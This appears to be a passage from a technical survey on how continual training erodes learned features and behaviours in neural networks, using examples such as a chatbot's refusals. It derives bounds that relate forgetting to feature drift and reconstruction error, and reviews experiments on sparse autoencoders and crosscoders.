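A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two feature vectors of length 1 are at 60 degrees to each other, $\phi_1^\top\phi_2 = 0.5$, so each has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. Capacity can fall because a feature rotates towards another one, or because its vector shrinks (fading). If $\phi_1$ shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops from 0.8 to 0.5. It drops by the same amount if $\phi_1$ stays the same and $\phi_2$ doubles in length, so a feature can become harder to read without changing.

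Capacity depends only on the feature vectors. It measures how well some linear readout could recover the feature, regardless of the actual readout. In all four chatbot examples it stays at 1 because the two directions remain at right angles, so it does not detect the three lost refusals. The alignment $\gamma_1$ falls from 1 to 0.2 when the readout of danger weakens. But it stays at 1 in the lethal-dose example, where only the medical feature's alignment changes, and when the danger feature fires weakly.

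Masip and colleagues regard lost capacity as permanent damage. In readout misalignment, the feature is still readable but the existing readout no longer fits it, and they think a developer could in principle repair this by adjusting the readout. They add that repair may fail when many features overlap, because the old readout may have depended on a particular arrangement of the features that made their noise cancel out.

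### How a gradient step moves a feature

To find out when training causes this damage, Masip and colleagues work out what gradient descent does to the feature-reader model. Task B gets its own readout $w$, and the loss is half the squared error. For a single example, the gradient with respect to $\phi_i$ is $(\hat y - y)\, f_i(x)\, w$, which is the error times the feature's activation times the readout. Substituting $\hat y = \sum_j \gamma_j f_j(x)$ and averaging over task B gives their theorem:

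$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_i] = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j \Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\, w.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Sigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f_i(x) f_j(x)]$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ fire together. The contribution of feature $i$, $\beta_i = \mathbb{E}[y(x) f_i(x)]$, measures how well it predicts the right answer. The bracketed term is the average error weighted by the feature's activation. Each step therefore moves the feature vector along the new task's readout, and moves it further if the feature fires on examples where the model's error is large.

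For example, suppose the danger feature is the only active feature, with value 1, on every example of a new task whose correct answer is −1, and the new task's readout is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then $\gamma_1 = 0.6$, $\Sigma_{11} = 1$ and $\beta_1 = -1$, so the bracket is 1.6. With a step size of 0.1, $\phi_1$ moves from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.90, -0.13)$. The old task's readout is still $(1,0)$, but its output falls from 1 to about 0.90, so one training step has weakened the old behaviour by about a tenth.

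In the best case, task B never activates any of task A's features, so $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are zero for those features and their vectors don't move. Task A also keeps its own readout, so its outputs don't change. Within the toy model, this proves that task A's behaviour survives training on task B.

However, the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model takes the feature activations $f(x)$ as its input, so training cannot change when a feature fires. Each task has its own readout, so training on B cannot damage the readout for A. The theorem also assumes that the researchers know every relevant feature in advance, that activations are never negative, that the layer encodes features linearly, and that gradient descent adjusts each feature vector directly. In a real network, gradient descent adjusts weights that many features share. Masip and colleagues hope the qualitative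 conclusions hold when these assumptions are relaxed, and they offer supporting experiments.

They also analyse a version in which all tasks share one set of readouts, as in a classifier whose list of classes keeps growing. During task B, the correct score for every old class is zero. Gradient descent then also pushes any feature that fires on the new data away from the readouts of the old classes it used to support. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this push is strong only for new examples that the model confuses with an old class.

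### How separate can two tasks be?

Large models seem to come close to the best case only with very unusual data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) examines how teaching a language model new facts affects the ones it already knows, and compares the model's internal representations of the new facts' subjects with those of subjects it has already stored. When the new subjects were random identifier codes, their representations overlapped least with those of real entities, and forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even after a million new facts. With meaningful subjects, overlap and forgetting both grew sharply. Ranking four kinds of subject by their overlap in the original model, before any of this training, gave exactly the same order as ranking them by forgetting afterwards. Overlap is therefore useful for predicting which update will cause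 more forgetting, but the ranking doesn't set an upper limit on how much.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), the representations of all facts, old and new, share a common component, even when the facts are about unrelated subjects. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors on them are similar, so training shifts every representation in the same direction. In a small model of this process, performance on the old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded. It recovered because normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, reversed the shared shift. A sudden fall in accuracy may therefore reflect a shift common to all the old representations, with little damage to what distinguishes one fact from another.

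### Conflicting, useless and strengthened features

According to the theorem, feature vectors move most when task A's features also fire in task B, alongside features that B's readout depends on, but have the opposite role there. Masip and colleagues tested this with 80 features packed into 20 dimensions. They trained the model on five tasks in a row, with five readouts per task, and averaged over five random seeds. They scored each task as $1/(1 + \text{mean squared error})$ and measured forgetting as the average fraction of that score lost by the end of the sequence.

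Forgetting was close to zero when tasks shared no features. When tasks shared all their features, forgetting was 0.33 if the features had opposite roles in successive tasks, 0.36 if the old features were irrelevant to the new task, and 0.21 if their roles were identical. Irrelevant features thus led to slightly more forgetting than conflicting ones, although conflict was the worst case in the theory. Masip and colleagues suggest that training on the new task puts no pressure on the network to keep irrelevant features readable.

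The figure of 0.21 is surprising because those tasks agreed about every feature. A fresh linear readout, trained on the old tasks with the activations left unchanged, recovered almost all of the lost performance. The features were intact, but their vectors had grown by about 44%, so the old readout, tuned to the smaller vectors, produced outputs that were too large. CKA, a standard measure of how similar two sets of activations are, remained high throughout, so a developer using it as a safety check would have seen little wrong. This example depends on the task, which was to output exact numbers. A classifier that picks the highest score would give the same answers if all its scores grew by 44%.

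When the roles were opposite, the feature vectors grew by a similar amount and their capacity rose, but even fresh readouts lost 0.16 of the score. The new tasks had rearranged the vectors, which made the old combination of features harder to separate from noise. Stronger features and higher capacity are therefore not reliable evidence that a behaviour has survived.

That qualifies a more hopeful result from Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They also built a toy world with known features, but trained the network with replay, mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into each batch. The features most at risk had short vectors and overlapped heavily with others. Features with long vectors tended to last even when they overlapped, so superposition alone did not determine forgetting. But Wasilewski and colleagues count a feature as forgotten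 when its vector shrinks. The features that grew by 44% would count as preserved by that measure, so it cannot show whether the behaviour survived.

### Weight decay, more readouts and more layers

Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the feature-reader model, a feature that the new task never uses gets no gradient to offset the shrinkage, so it fades even in the best case, although its direction doesn't change.

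In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) prove a similar result for networks trained until their features settle into a stable pattern. They assume that forgotten data behave like data the network has never seen, and support this with measurements. Under this assumption, each training step multiplies the average activation of an old class by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the activation halves about every 13,900 steps. Turning weight decay off isn't an obvious remedy, because weight decay also limits the growth of activations for current classes, and that growth makes old classes harder to tell apart.

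Forgetting also depends on the number of readouts. A new task may put no pressure on an irrelevant feature if the feature's vector is at right angles to the new readout. In a layer with $m$ dimensions, one readout leaves $m - 1$ dimensions free for such features, whereas $p$ readouts may leave only $m - p$, or none if $p$ is at least $m$. When Masip and colleagues added readouts to their model, features lost more capacity and the model forgot more. This is unfavourable for language models, because their last layer typically has a readout for each of tens of thousands of word pieces, far more than it has dimensions.

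Depth undermines the best case altogether. Suppose two layers of weights produce the feature vectors, so that $\Phi = W_2 W_1$, and feature $i$ never fires in task B. Gradient descent then leaves column $i$ of $W_1$ alone, but it still changes $W_2$ for the sake of other features. The vector of the unused feature moves by

$$\Delta\phi_i = \Delta W_2\, W_1 e_i,$$

where $e_i$ picks out column $i$. This is zero only if the change in $W_2$ happens to miss that column. In the experiments by Masip and colleagues, deeper encoders nearly wiped out the capacity of features when tasks shared them. Tasks with no features in common also suffered some forgetting, mostly because their feature vectors grew and no longer matched the old readouts. These encoders had no non-linear steps, so depth alone was enough to cause the problem.

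An earlier experiment showed unused features drifting in a deep network. Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022), in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, trained a four-layer network on invented tasks that alternated between two known sets of low-level features. The network's learned features moved closer to the true ones during tasks that used them and further away during tasks that didn't. Their similarity to the true features levelled off at around 0.8 because some of the progress was lost each time they went unused.

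### Readable features with failing readouts

Researchers estimate how much forgetting in trained networks is due to the readout by freezing the network, training a new linear readout on data from the old task, and comparing its accuracy with the original readout's. If the new readout does much better, the network still contains information needed for the old task.

*Diagnosing Catastrophe* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) compares original and fresh readouts in a small image classifier trained on ten groups of classes in turn, each with its own readout. As training continued, accuracy on earlier tasks fell quickly with the original readouts but much less with fresh ones. Anthes and colleagues found that this was only partly because features learned for other tasks happened to be useful for the old one. The accuracy of fresh readouts on a task also jumped when the network learned that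 task and stayed above its earlier level for several tasks afterwards, so the network had kept something specific to it.

They then tried to reverse the movement of the activations, using only a rotation, a shift and a uniform change of scale. This closed about half of the gap between the original and the fresh readouts. Much of the forgetting was therefore like the rotation of the chatbot's features, except that the readout stayed fixed. If $\phi_1$ turns to $(0,1)$ while $w$ remains $(1,0)$, the output on the dangerous request drops from 1 to 0, even though the danger feature is still perfectly readable.

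"Preserving a feature" can mean keeping its direction or keeping it readable, and neither is enough to preserve the behaviour. Lanzillotta and colleagues distinguish deep forgetting, a loss of readability, from shallow forgetting, a loss of output accuracy. They support the distinction with a theorem and with measurements of how replay affects each. On three image datasets, a small store of old examples was enough to keep old classes separable by a fresh linear readout. Restoring the network's own accuracy took a much larger store, and the gap between its accuracy and the fresh readout's closed completely only when nearly all the old data was available. The gap was smaller in networks with a separate readout for each task.

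When only a few old examples are stored, many different boundaries between the classes fit them perfectly, and training can settle on one that misclassifies other old examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, replaying any non-zero fraction of the old data keeps the classes linearly separable in the long run, so the features survive further training. In the accompanying experiments, the outputs fail even though the features survive.

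Filus, Faber and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, reached a compatible conclusion about individual concepts. Using SAEs on vision models, they found that old concepts were often hidden from the model's output but still linearly recoverable. The deployed model still uses its old readout, however. Training a new one could help repair the behaviour, but it requires suitable data from the old task, which a continual learner may no longer have.

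### Following features through a Vision Transformer

To follow features through a real network, researchers can't simply compare an SAE trained before an update with one trained after it, because the two may find different features. Masip and colleagues instead use a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on several versions of a model at once. It takes the activations $a^{t}(x)$ that every version $t$ produces for the same input and combines them into a single list of feature values:

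$$f(x) = g\Big(\sum_t W^{t}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{t}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad a^{t}(x) \approx W^{t}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{t}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each version has its own decoder. Column $i$ of $W^{t}_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector of feature $i$ in version $t$, so researchers can track how that vector rotates or shrinks from one version to the next.

They applied this to a small Vision Transformer, an image classifier with six layers and 128 dimensions. They trained it on Split CIFAR-10, which divides small photographs in ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. The first task was to distinguish dogs from trucks, and the second was to distinguish cats from cars. Each task had its own readout, and the training included no method to prevent forgetting. They repeated the training with four random seeds, trained a crosscoder for each, and followed the five most important features of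 every task. A feature's importance was $\beta_i \gamma_i$, its contribution to the task times its alignment with the readout.

Accuracy on each task fell as the model learned later ones. The important features kept firing and did not overlap much more than before, but their vectors generally became shorter. They grew longer after the second task, though, probably because cats and cars resemble dogs and trucks. Masip and colleagues trained this model without weight decay, so learning the later tasks must have shortened the vectors.

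To test whether misaligned readouts caused the forgetting, they built a new readout for each old task by summing the current vectors of its important features, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only rotated, this should have restored accuracy. It did so for the first task, which shares features with the second, but made little difference for the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this model.

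That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Shortening every feature vector equally would not change which class gets the higher score, so fading must have caused the damage by letting other signals outweigh the old ones. The repair used only a few features from an approximate decomposition, and may have failed because it left out something the model needed. The crosscoder also gives each feature a single value per input, shared by all versions of the model. If a feature fires less strongly in a later version, the crosscoder must represent this with a shorter vector, so apparent fading may partly be a change in when the feature fires.

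The mechanism also varied with the set-up. When the researchers repeated the study with one shared readout for all ten classes, feature vectors shrank less sharply and overlap seemed to play a larger part. In the original set-up, features in two earlier layers gained capacity during training, whereas previous studies had found early layers to be mostly stable. Many of the important features for dogs and trucks responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, so preserving them would have helped the test score without preserving any ability to recognise a dog.

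Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary because of their small scale. They warn that crosscoder features are not ground truth and that the decompositions depend on how researchers tune them. They also warn that their framework assumes features remain linear throughout training, which is questionable once a feature has faded.

Repair after training worked even less well in *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a study of language models. The paper traces forgetting to the output embeddings, the vectors that score each possible next word piece, and specifically to those for pieces that never occur in the new training data. During training, these vectors drift partly in a common direction. Subtracting some of that shared drift afterwards recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting across three settings without replay, and subtracting all of it harmed performance on the new material. Removing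 the rest of the change to the embeddings instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, because that part of the update had been compensating for the drift and keeping some old abilities working. Restoring one part of a trained network can therefore do harm when other parts have adapted to its change. In the chatbot example, restoring the old readout after the features have rotated would cut the output from 1 to 0.

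## When can a bound on forgetting be reduced to a bound on feature change?

In a trained network, one update can change the readout, the protected feature and everything around that feature at once. To prove that a behaviour survives, a developer has to bound the combined effect of these changes on the output. The argument below derives such a bound using little more than the triangle inequality (the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths). It is assembled here from standard steps because no published theorem appears to split a layer's change into protected features, other features and reconstruction error.

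### Four sources of change

Cut the old model in two at the layer that contains the feature. Let $h$ be everything up to that layer and $g$ everything after it, so that the output scores for an input $x$ are $g(h(x))$. Training turns these into $h'$ and $g'$. A split like the earlier one for a single readout works here too. Adding and subtracting $g(h'(x))$, the output of the old later layers when they receive the new activation, gives

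$$g'(h'(x)) - g(h(x)) = \underbrace{g'(h'(x)) - g(h'(x))}_{\text{later layers changed}} + \underbrace{g(h'(x)) - g(h(x))}_{\text{activation changed}}.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $g$ is the largest factor by which $g$ can magnify a change in its input, so the part due to the activation has length at most $L\,\|h'(x) - h(x)\|$.

Next, write both activations in one dictionary of fixed directions $\phi_i$, each of length 1, such as the decoder columns of an SAE trained on the old model. Let $P$ be the set of protected features and $O$ the set of all the others:

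$$h(x) = b + \sum_{i \in P} f_i(x)\,\phi_i + \sum_{i \in O} f_i(x)\,\phi_i + e(x).$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $e(x)$ is the reconstruction error. The new activation has the same form, with values $f'_i(x)$ and error $e'(x)$. Both equations hold for any dictionary, however poor, because the error makes up whatever the features leave out. Subtracting one from the other and applying the triangle inequality gives

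$$\|g'(h'(x)) - g(h(x))\| \;\le\; R + L\,(D_P + D_O + D_e),$$

with

$$R = \|g'(h'(x)) - g(h'(x))\|, \qquad D_e = \|e'(x) - e(x)\|,$$

$$D_P = \Big\|\sum_{i \in P} \big(f'_i(x) - f_i(x)\big)\phi_i\Big\|, \qquad D_O = \Big\|\sum_{i \in O} \big(f'_i(x) - f_i(x)\big)\phi_i\Big\|.$$

With cross-entropy, changing the output scores by a vector of length $s$ changes the loss by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Averaging over the inputs of an old task $A$ turns the inequality into a bound on forgetting:

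$$F_A \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\big[R + L\,(D_P + D_O + D_e)\big].$$

The protected features may account for little of this bound. For example, with the invented values $R = 0$, $L = 3$, $D_P = 0.02$, $D_O = 0.30$ and $D_e = 0.20$, the output can change by at most 1.56. Protecting the chosen features perfectly would lower this bound only to 1.50.

A bound on forgetting becomes a bound on change in the protected features only when something else removes or limits the remaining terms. Each term has its own remedy, and some of the remedies are much easier to check than others:

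| Term | Assumption that removes it | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| $R$, later layers changed | Every weight after the layer stays fixed | Yes, by comparing weights |
| $D_P$, protected features drifted | Their values on old inputs stay fixed | Yes on stored inputs, statistically on others |
| $D_O$, other features drifted | The protected set is complete, so the later layers ignore the rest | Only in part, because experiments cover a few of the possible changes |
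| $D_e$, error drifted | The dictionary captures everything the later layers use, before and after training | Its size on stored inputs, but only after training |

### Published theorems about whole activations

The closest published results use a single drift term for the entire activation. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* trains a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in sequence, each inflecting words in a different language. The final layer, a matrix $U$ that scores every possible next word piece, never changes. Cutting the model just before $U$ makes $R$ zero and $L$ equal to $\|U\|$, the largest factor by which $U$ can stretch a vector. The paper proves that the average loss on an old task can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|U\|$ times the root-mean-square drift of the last activation on that task's inputs.

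The proof of this theorem has no gaps and does not depend on interpretability, but the theorem bounds only the loss on a fixed reference answer. A model can behave quite differently when it writes its own answers. After the seven tasks, one version of the model in these experiments had a 0.10 lower loss on reference solutions to mathematics problems, but the number of problems it solved had fallen from 71 to 32 out of 128. The number of responses without a readable final answer rose from 56 to 96, so much of the damage may have been to the format of its answers.

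Kazanskii (2026), in *Geometry of Forgetting*, proves a version for individual answers. Let the margin $m$ be the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one, and let $\Delta$ be the change in this margin when the new classifier receives the old activation. If the model used to get an example right and now gets it wrong, then

$$L_m\,\|h'(x) - h(x)\| + \Delta \;\ge\; m,$$

where $L_m$ is the Lipschitz constant of the new classifier's margin. With a margin of 5, an $L_m$ of 2 and a $\Delta$ of 1, the activation must have moved by at least 2 for the model to forget the example.

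The order of subtraction affects which quantities a developer can know before training. Kazanskii measures the classifier's change at the old activation, which a developer can store, but $L_m$ belongs to the new classifier and so is unknown until training ends. In the four-term inequality, $L$ belongs to the later layers as they were before training, so a developer can estimate it in advance, but $R$ depends on activations that don't exist yet. If the later layers stay fixed, this difference between the two bounds disappears.

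Large drift is necessary for forgetting under a fixed classifier, but it isn't sufficient. Kazanskii tested how well drift between successive passes over the data distinguished the examples an image classifier forgot from the ones it kept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, drift alone scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on three benchmarks and 0.51 on a fourth, which had 200 classes. A monitor based on drift could therefore raise many false alarms, even if the theorem behind it is correct.

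Other theorems bound the drift itself. *FFNB* (2021) bounds how far a layer's output on old inputs can move when each update stays in directions that the old activations barely use. This bound includes a product of the weight matrices' norms. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) bounds a layer's drift as more tasks follow, and analyses how fast the bound grows and its eventual value. It assumes that a linear transformation can align a layer's weights at different stages of training. Experiments give this assumption some support, but alignment alone would not protect a fixed readout, because the readout would still use the old directions after the features had rotated.

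Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closest to interpretability. They train an SAE at the end of each task, use it to set limits on drift in a small number of directions, and derive a conditional bound on how far the output of a fixed readout can move. They also define an error for what those directions leave out, which plays much the same role as $D_O$ and $D_e$. The SAE is used to choose the directions, and the bound doesn't use causal experiments on individual features.

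### Fixing the later layers

Freezing every layer after the feature makes $R$ zero for every input, including untested ones. This assumption is the easiest to verify but probably restricts learning the most, since a feature in the middle of a network may have half of the model after it. All new learning would then have to happen in the earlier layers, where it is more likely to change the feature.

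Without freezing, a developer can still measure $R$ on stored inputs by running each new activation through both the old and the new later layers. This requires a saved copy of the old weights and one extra run per input. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* recorded the inputs and outputs of each block of layers without making these extra runs, and notes that these records cannot separate the effect of a changed block from the effect of a changed input.

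Cutting the model at a later layer leaves fewer layers to freeze, but lets more of the network contribute to the drift. *Drift and Dependence* (2026) studies this tradeoff in image classifiers of several depths by multiplying the drift at each layer by an estimate of how much the later layers amplify it. The product was smallest at an intermediate layer in all 12 settings. The study's drift differs somewhat from the $D$ in the inequality, because it is already large at the network's input, where an unchanged old example cannot have drifted. Still, the result suggests that the best layer for a bound may be an intermediate one, which is not necessarily the layer where researchers found their feature.

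In an experiment by Kazanskii, limiting drift at an early layer while leaving later layers free did not reduce forgetting. A small network with three hidden layers learned to classify handwritten digits in five stages, while also training on 40 stored examples from each earlier stage. Kazanskii added a penalty for changes in the activations of those stored examples. Mean forgetting was about 33% with the penalty on the first hidden layer, the same as with no penalty, and about 26% with the penalty on the last hidden layer. One likely reason is that penalizing drift in the first layer does not limit $R$.

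### The rest of the activation

Even if the later layers stay fixed, the protected features still share their layer with thousands of others. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen SAE as its dictionary of features and measures each feature's drift as the average absolute change in its value. The paper uses this to build a training penalty and does not derive a bound on forgetting, but its choices show what the terms $D_O$ and $D_e$ look like in a real language model.

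They give each feature its own drift limit, because a limit on the average would let a few features drift far if the rest barely moved. Small drifts can also add up. If 1,000 features each drift by 0.01, the activation moves by about 0.32 if their directions are all at right angles to each other, and by 10 if they all point the same way. The SAEs they use for Gemma 2 have more features per layer (16,384) than the layer has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.

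Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model uses for a behaviour, and experiments may have missed a backup component. One way round this is to protect the whole dictionary. One version of Ning and colleagues' method stores activations from 200 training sequences per task and penalises drift in every feature on those sequences. If such a limit held exactly, $D_O$ would be zero because there would be no other features. But then it would make no difference which features researchers had found to cause the behaviour, because the developer would be preserving the entire activation, apart from the error, as one would already do when applying the theorems about whole activations.

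The reconstruction error can be large. Ning and colleagues found that the public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed only about 57% of the variance in the activations on their data. Because variance is a squared quantity, the missing 43% corresponds to an error about 0.66 times as large as the activation's typical distance from its average. They trained a replacement that explained about 90%, which still leaves an error about 0.32 times that distance. The inequality depends only on how much the error changes, so a large error is harmless if it stays the same. However, the penalty on features doesn't stop the error from changing.

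A change can also go into the error without appearing as feature drift. In these SAEs, a feature's value is zero until its signal passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and training raises the signal on an old input from 0 to 0.9. The feature's measured drift is zero, so the whole 0.9 goes into the error, and with $L = 3$ it could change the output by 2.7. When Ning and colleagues have stored examples to compare with, they limit the drift of the signal before the threshold is applied, so that they can detect an inactive feature that is getting close to firing.

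To check whether the old SAE still works after training, the developer can run old inputs through the new model, apply the SAE and see whether its reconstruction error has grown. If training has introduced directions that the SAE never encountered, they will show up in this error. It is harder to tell whether "the danger feature" still detects danger. The inequality holds either way, because it depends only on values and lengths, but a developer who chose which features to protect by their labels needs those labels to still be accurate.

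### Drift on which inputs?

Every term in the inequality refers to the same input $x$, and a bound on forgetting averages over inputs from the old task, so a limit on drift over other text does not bound forgetting. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* shows how much drift on old-task inputs can differ from drift on other text, by comparing three ways of teaching its model the seven tasks. The first writes only to the lookup table near the start of the model. The others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. "Shared LoRA" keeps training the same added matrices on every task, while "merged LoRA" trains a new set for each task and adds it to the model's weights before the next.

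| Method | Drift on general mathematics and code | Drift on old-task inputs | Average rise in loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 21% | 39% | 0.31 |
| Shared LoRA | 68% | 38% | 0.30 |
| Merged LoRA | 50% | 30% | 0.16 |

The percentages give the size of the drift relative to the size of the activation. On general text, the lookup table drifted by far the least, but it forgot old tasks as badly as shared LoRA. Drift on the old tasks' own inputs tracked forgetting much more closely. Across 18 combinations of task and method, its rank correlation with the rise in loss was 0.85, and in a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B it was 0.71. These figures come from a single training run per method and one order of tasks.

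The result matters for any method that keeps no old data. One version of Ning and colleagues' method keeps none and measures feature drift only on the task the model is currently learning. This may well reduce forgetting, but it limits drift on new inputs, while the bound depends on drift on old ones. Applying the bound would require assuming that the features of old inputs drift no more than those of new inputs, which can't be tested without old inputs. Even with stored examples, extending a limit on drift to unseen inputs requires the usual allowance for sampling error.

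### What a causal finding contributes

A causal finding puts a lower limit on how sensitive the behaviour is to a feature, and therefore on $L$, but the bound requires an upper limit. Suppose the danger feature has value 4 on some request, and ablating it lowers the refusal score by 6. The ablation changed the activation by 4, so $g$ magnified that change by a factor of 1.5, and $L$ must be at least 1.5. If the ablation had lowered the score by 60, $L$ would have to be at least 15. For the same change in activation, a larger effect on the score requires a larger $L$, which weakens the guarantee for a given total drift.

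Giving each part of the activation its own constant is fairer to the finding:

$$\|g'(h'(x)) - g(h(x))\| \;\le\; R + L_P D_P + L_O D_O + L_e D_e.$$

Here $L_P$, $L_O$ and $L_e$ are the largest factors by which $g$ magnifies changes in the protected features, the other features and the error. A large causal effect of the protected features on the output shows that $L_P$ is large, so the developer has good reason to keep $D_P$ very small. But it gives no upper limit on $L_O$ or $L_e$, and the bound is useless without limits on $L_O D_O$ and $L_e D_e$.

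For example, let two models refuse whenever their output is positive, with outputs

$$y_1 = 5f_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_2 = 5f_1 - 100f_2.$$

On every dangerous request in the test set, $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$. Ablating feature 1 lowers the output by 5 in both models, and ablating feature 2 changes nothing in either, so the causal findings are identical. Now suppose training leaves the readout and feature 1 unchanged but raises feature 2 to 0.06 on the same requests. The first model's output stays at 5, but the second's falls to −1 and it stops refusing.

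Steering feature 2 upwards would have exposed the difference in this case. With thousands of other features, researchers would also have to steer combinations of them, by every amount that training might produce. Causal scrubbing, a method reviewed in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), does part of this. Researchers take the activations that their explanation implies should not matter, replace them with activations from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, that is direct evidence that the behaviour is insensitive to those changes, which ablating the protected feature cannot provide. But the evidence covers only the replacements they try, which come from a model with the old weights, and training may produce activations unlike any of them.

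Approximate causal abstraction has a similar limit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) scores an explanation by swapping internal activations between inputs and measuring how often the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. The score describes the network at one set of weights, and there appears to be no published theorem on how quickly it can fall as the weights change.

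Under strong assumptions, the same elementary method would show that a causal finding carries over to the new model. Patching a feature's value from input $s$ into input $x$ produces the activation $h(x) + (f(s) - f(x))\,\phi$. If training moves the activation for $x$ by at most $D$ and the feature's value on each input by at most $d$, the patched activation moves by at most $D + 2d$. With the later layers fixed, the patched output moves by at most $L(D + 2d)$, so every swap with a large enough margin still gives the same result. But this proof assumes a bound on $D$, the drift of the whole activation, which already bounds the change in the model's ordinary output by $LD$. Showing that the finding carries over is an additional result, but it does not make the behaviour any easier to guarantee.

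### When the constant is too large

Even with every assumption in place, the bound can be too loose to use. Imagine that ten fixed layers follow the feature and that each can at most double a change in its input. Together they can magnify a change by up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Suppose the developer keeps the total drift down to 0.01. The output, a score for refusing minus a score for complying, can then change by at most

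$$1{,}024 \times 0.01 = 10.24.$$

If that score was 5 on a dangerous request, it could fall to −5.24 without violating the proven bound, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. For that guarantee, the drift would have to stay below about 0.0049.

One could object that no real change would double at all ten layers. A global Lipschitz constant allows for activations that never occur and for the worst direction at every layer. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* therefore proves its multilayer drift result with local constants, which only need to hold on the straight line between each layer's old and new input. If the local factor in the example were 1.1 per layer, the total factor would be about 2.6 and the output could change by at most 0.026.

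Measurements suggest typical growth is much closer to this. When the model in that paper learned through its lookup table, with every later layer fixed, its drift on mathematics text was 4.25% of the activation's size after layer 12 and 36.39% after layer 48. Drift therefore grew by an average of about 6% per layer, whereas a factor of 2 at each of those 36 layers would allow it to grow almost 69 billion times.

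However, a proof cannot use a measured amplification factor as an upper bound, because the measured inputs may not include the worst one. In a small artificial setting, *Drift and Dependence* certifies an amplification factor by multiplying together the most that each later layer's weights can stretch a vector. It also uses a factor measured on data, which it acknowledges is only a lower bound on the true constant.

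Local constants can be proved for some networks, but they are easier to use after training, when the developer knows the old and new activations at the ends of each line. An advance guarantee has to cover every activation within the permitted drift and every activation those can produce in later layers. Permitting more drift enlarges all these regions, which can raise the constants and cancel the extra allowance for drift.

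Another reply is to use average drift to bound the share of examples a model forgets. Kazanskii's theorem implies that this share is at most the share for which drift and classifier change together are large enough to use up the margin. Suppose the classifier is fixed, every margin is 5, $L$ is 20 and the root-mean-square drift is 0.01. An example can be forgotten only if its activation moves by at least 0.25. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its typical size, implies that this happens for at most $(0.01/0.25)^2$, or 0.16%, of inputs. That guarantee would be useful for ordinary users, but not against an attacker. With $L = 1{,}024$, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%.

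The direction of drift also matters. Let $u_y$ and $u_c$ be the rows of $U$ that score the right answer and a competitor. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* shows that if the final layer is fixed and the last activation moves by a vector $v$, the right answer's lead over that competitor changes by exactly $(u_y - u_c)^\top v$. Drift at right angles to $u_y - u_c$ does not change this lead, however large the drift is. If the lead is 5 and $u_y - u_c$ has length 2, the activation must move by at least 2.5 to eliminate the lead. The smallest such distance over all competitors is a safe radius for that token, and a whole written answer is preserved if the drift at every position stays inside that position's radius.

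In the experiments, this safety margin often ran out on mathematics problems. The original model gave the first piece of the reference solution the highest score on ten of them. After all seven tasks, a different piece scored higher on four of the ten with the lookup table, nine with shared LoRA and all ten with merged LoRA. On code, the top-scoring piece stayed the same at all 60 such positions with every method. Ten problems are too few for firm conclusions about mathematics, but the contrast with code shows why a limit on drift needs a measurement of the margins it is meant to protect.

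Adding up worst cases over a sequence of updates loosens the bound further, because the triangle inequality is tight only when every update pushes in the same direction. With the lookup table, the squared drift on mathematics text after seven tasks was only about 15% of the sum of the squared changes from each task, because later updates largely reversed earlier ones, though nobody could have relied on that beforehand.

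### Cases where the reduction is exact

With a fixed linear readout $w$, no reconstruction error and a complete list of features, there is nothing left to bound except features. The feature-reader model of Masip and colleagues meets these conditions for an old task that keeps its own readout. Training changes only the feature vectors there, so the change in the old task's output is

$$\hat y'(x) - \hat y(x) = \sum_i (\gamma'_i - \gamma_i)\, f_i(x),$$

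where $\gamma_i$ is the alignment between the readout and feature $i$. This is an equation, so no Lipschitz constant makes it looser. It also covers every feature that fires on the input, and protecting just one of them is enough only if the readout ignores the rest.

A developer could also build the network so that its later layers receive only the protected features. If those layers stay fixed and the features keep their values on an input, the output on that input cannot change, however complicated the later layers are. This design removes $D_O$ and $D_e$, but it requires everything the model needs for the behaviour to pass through an explicit list of features. Finding an important feature in an ordinary language model does not show that the model has such a bottleneck.

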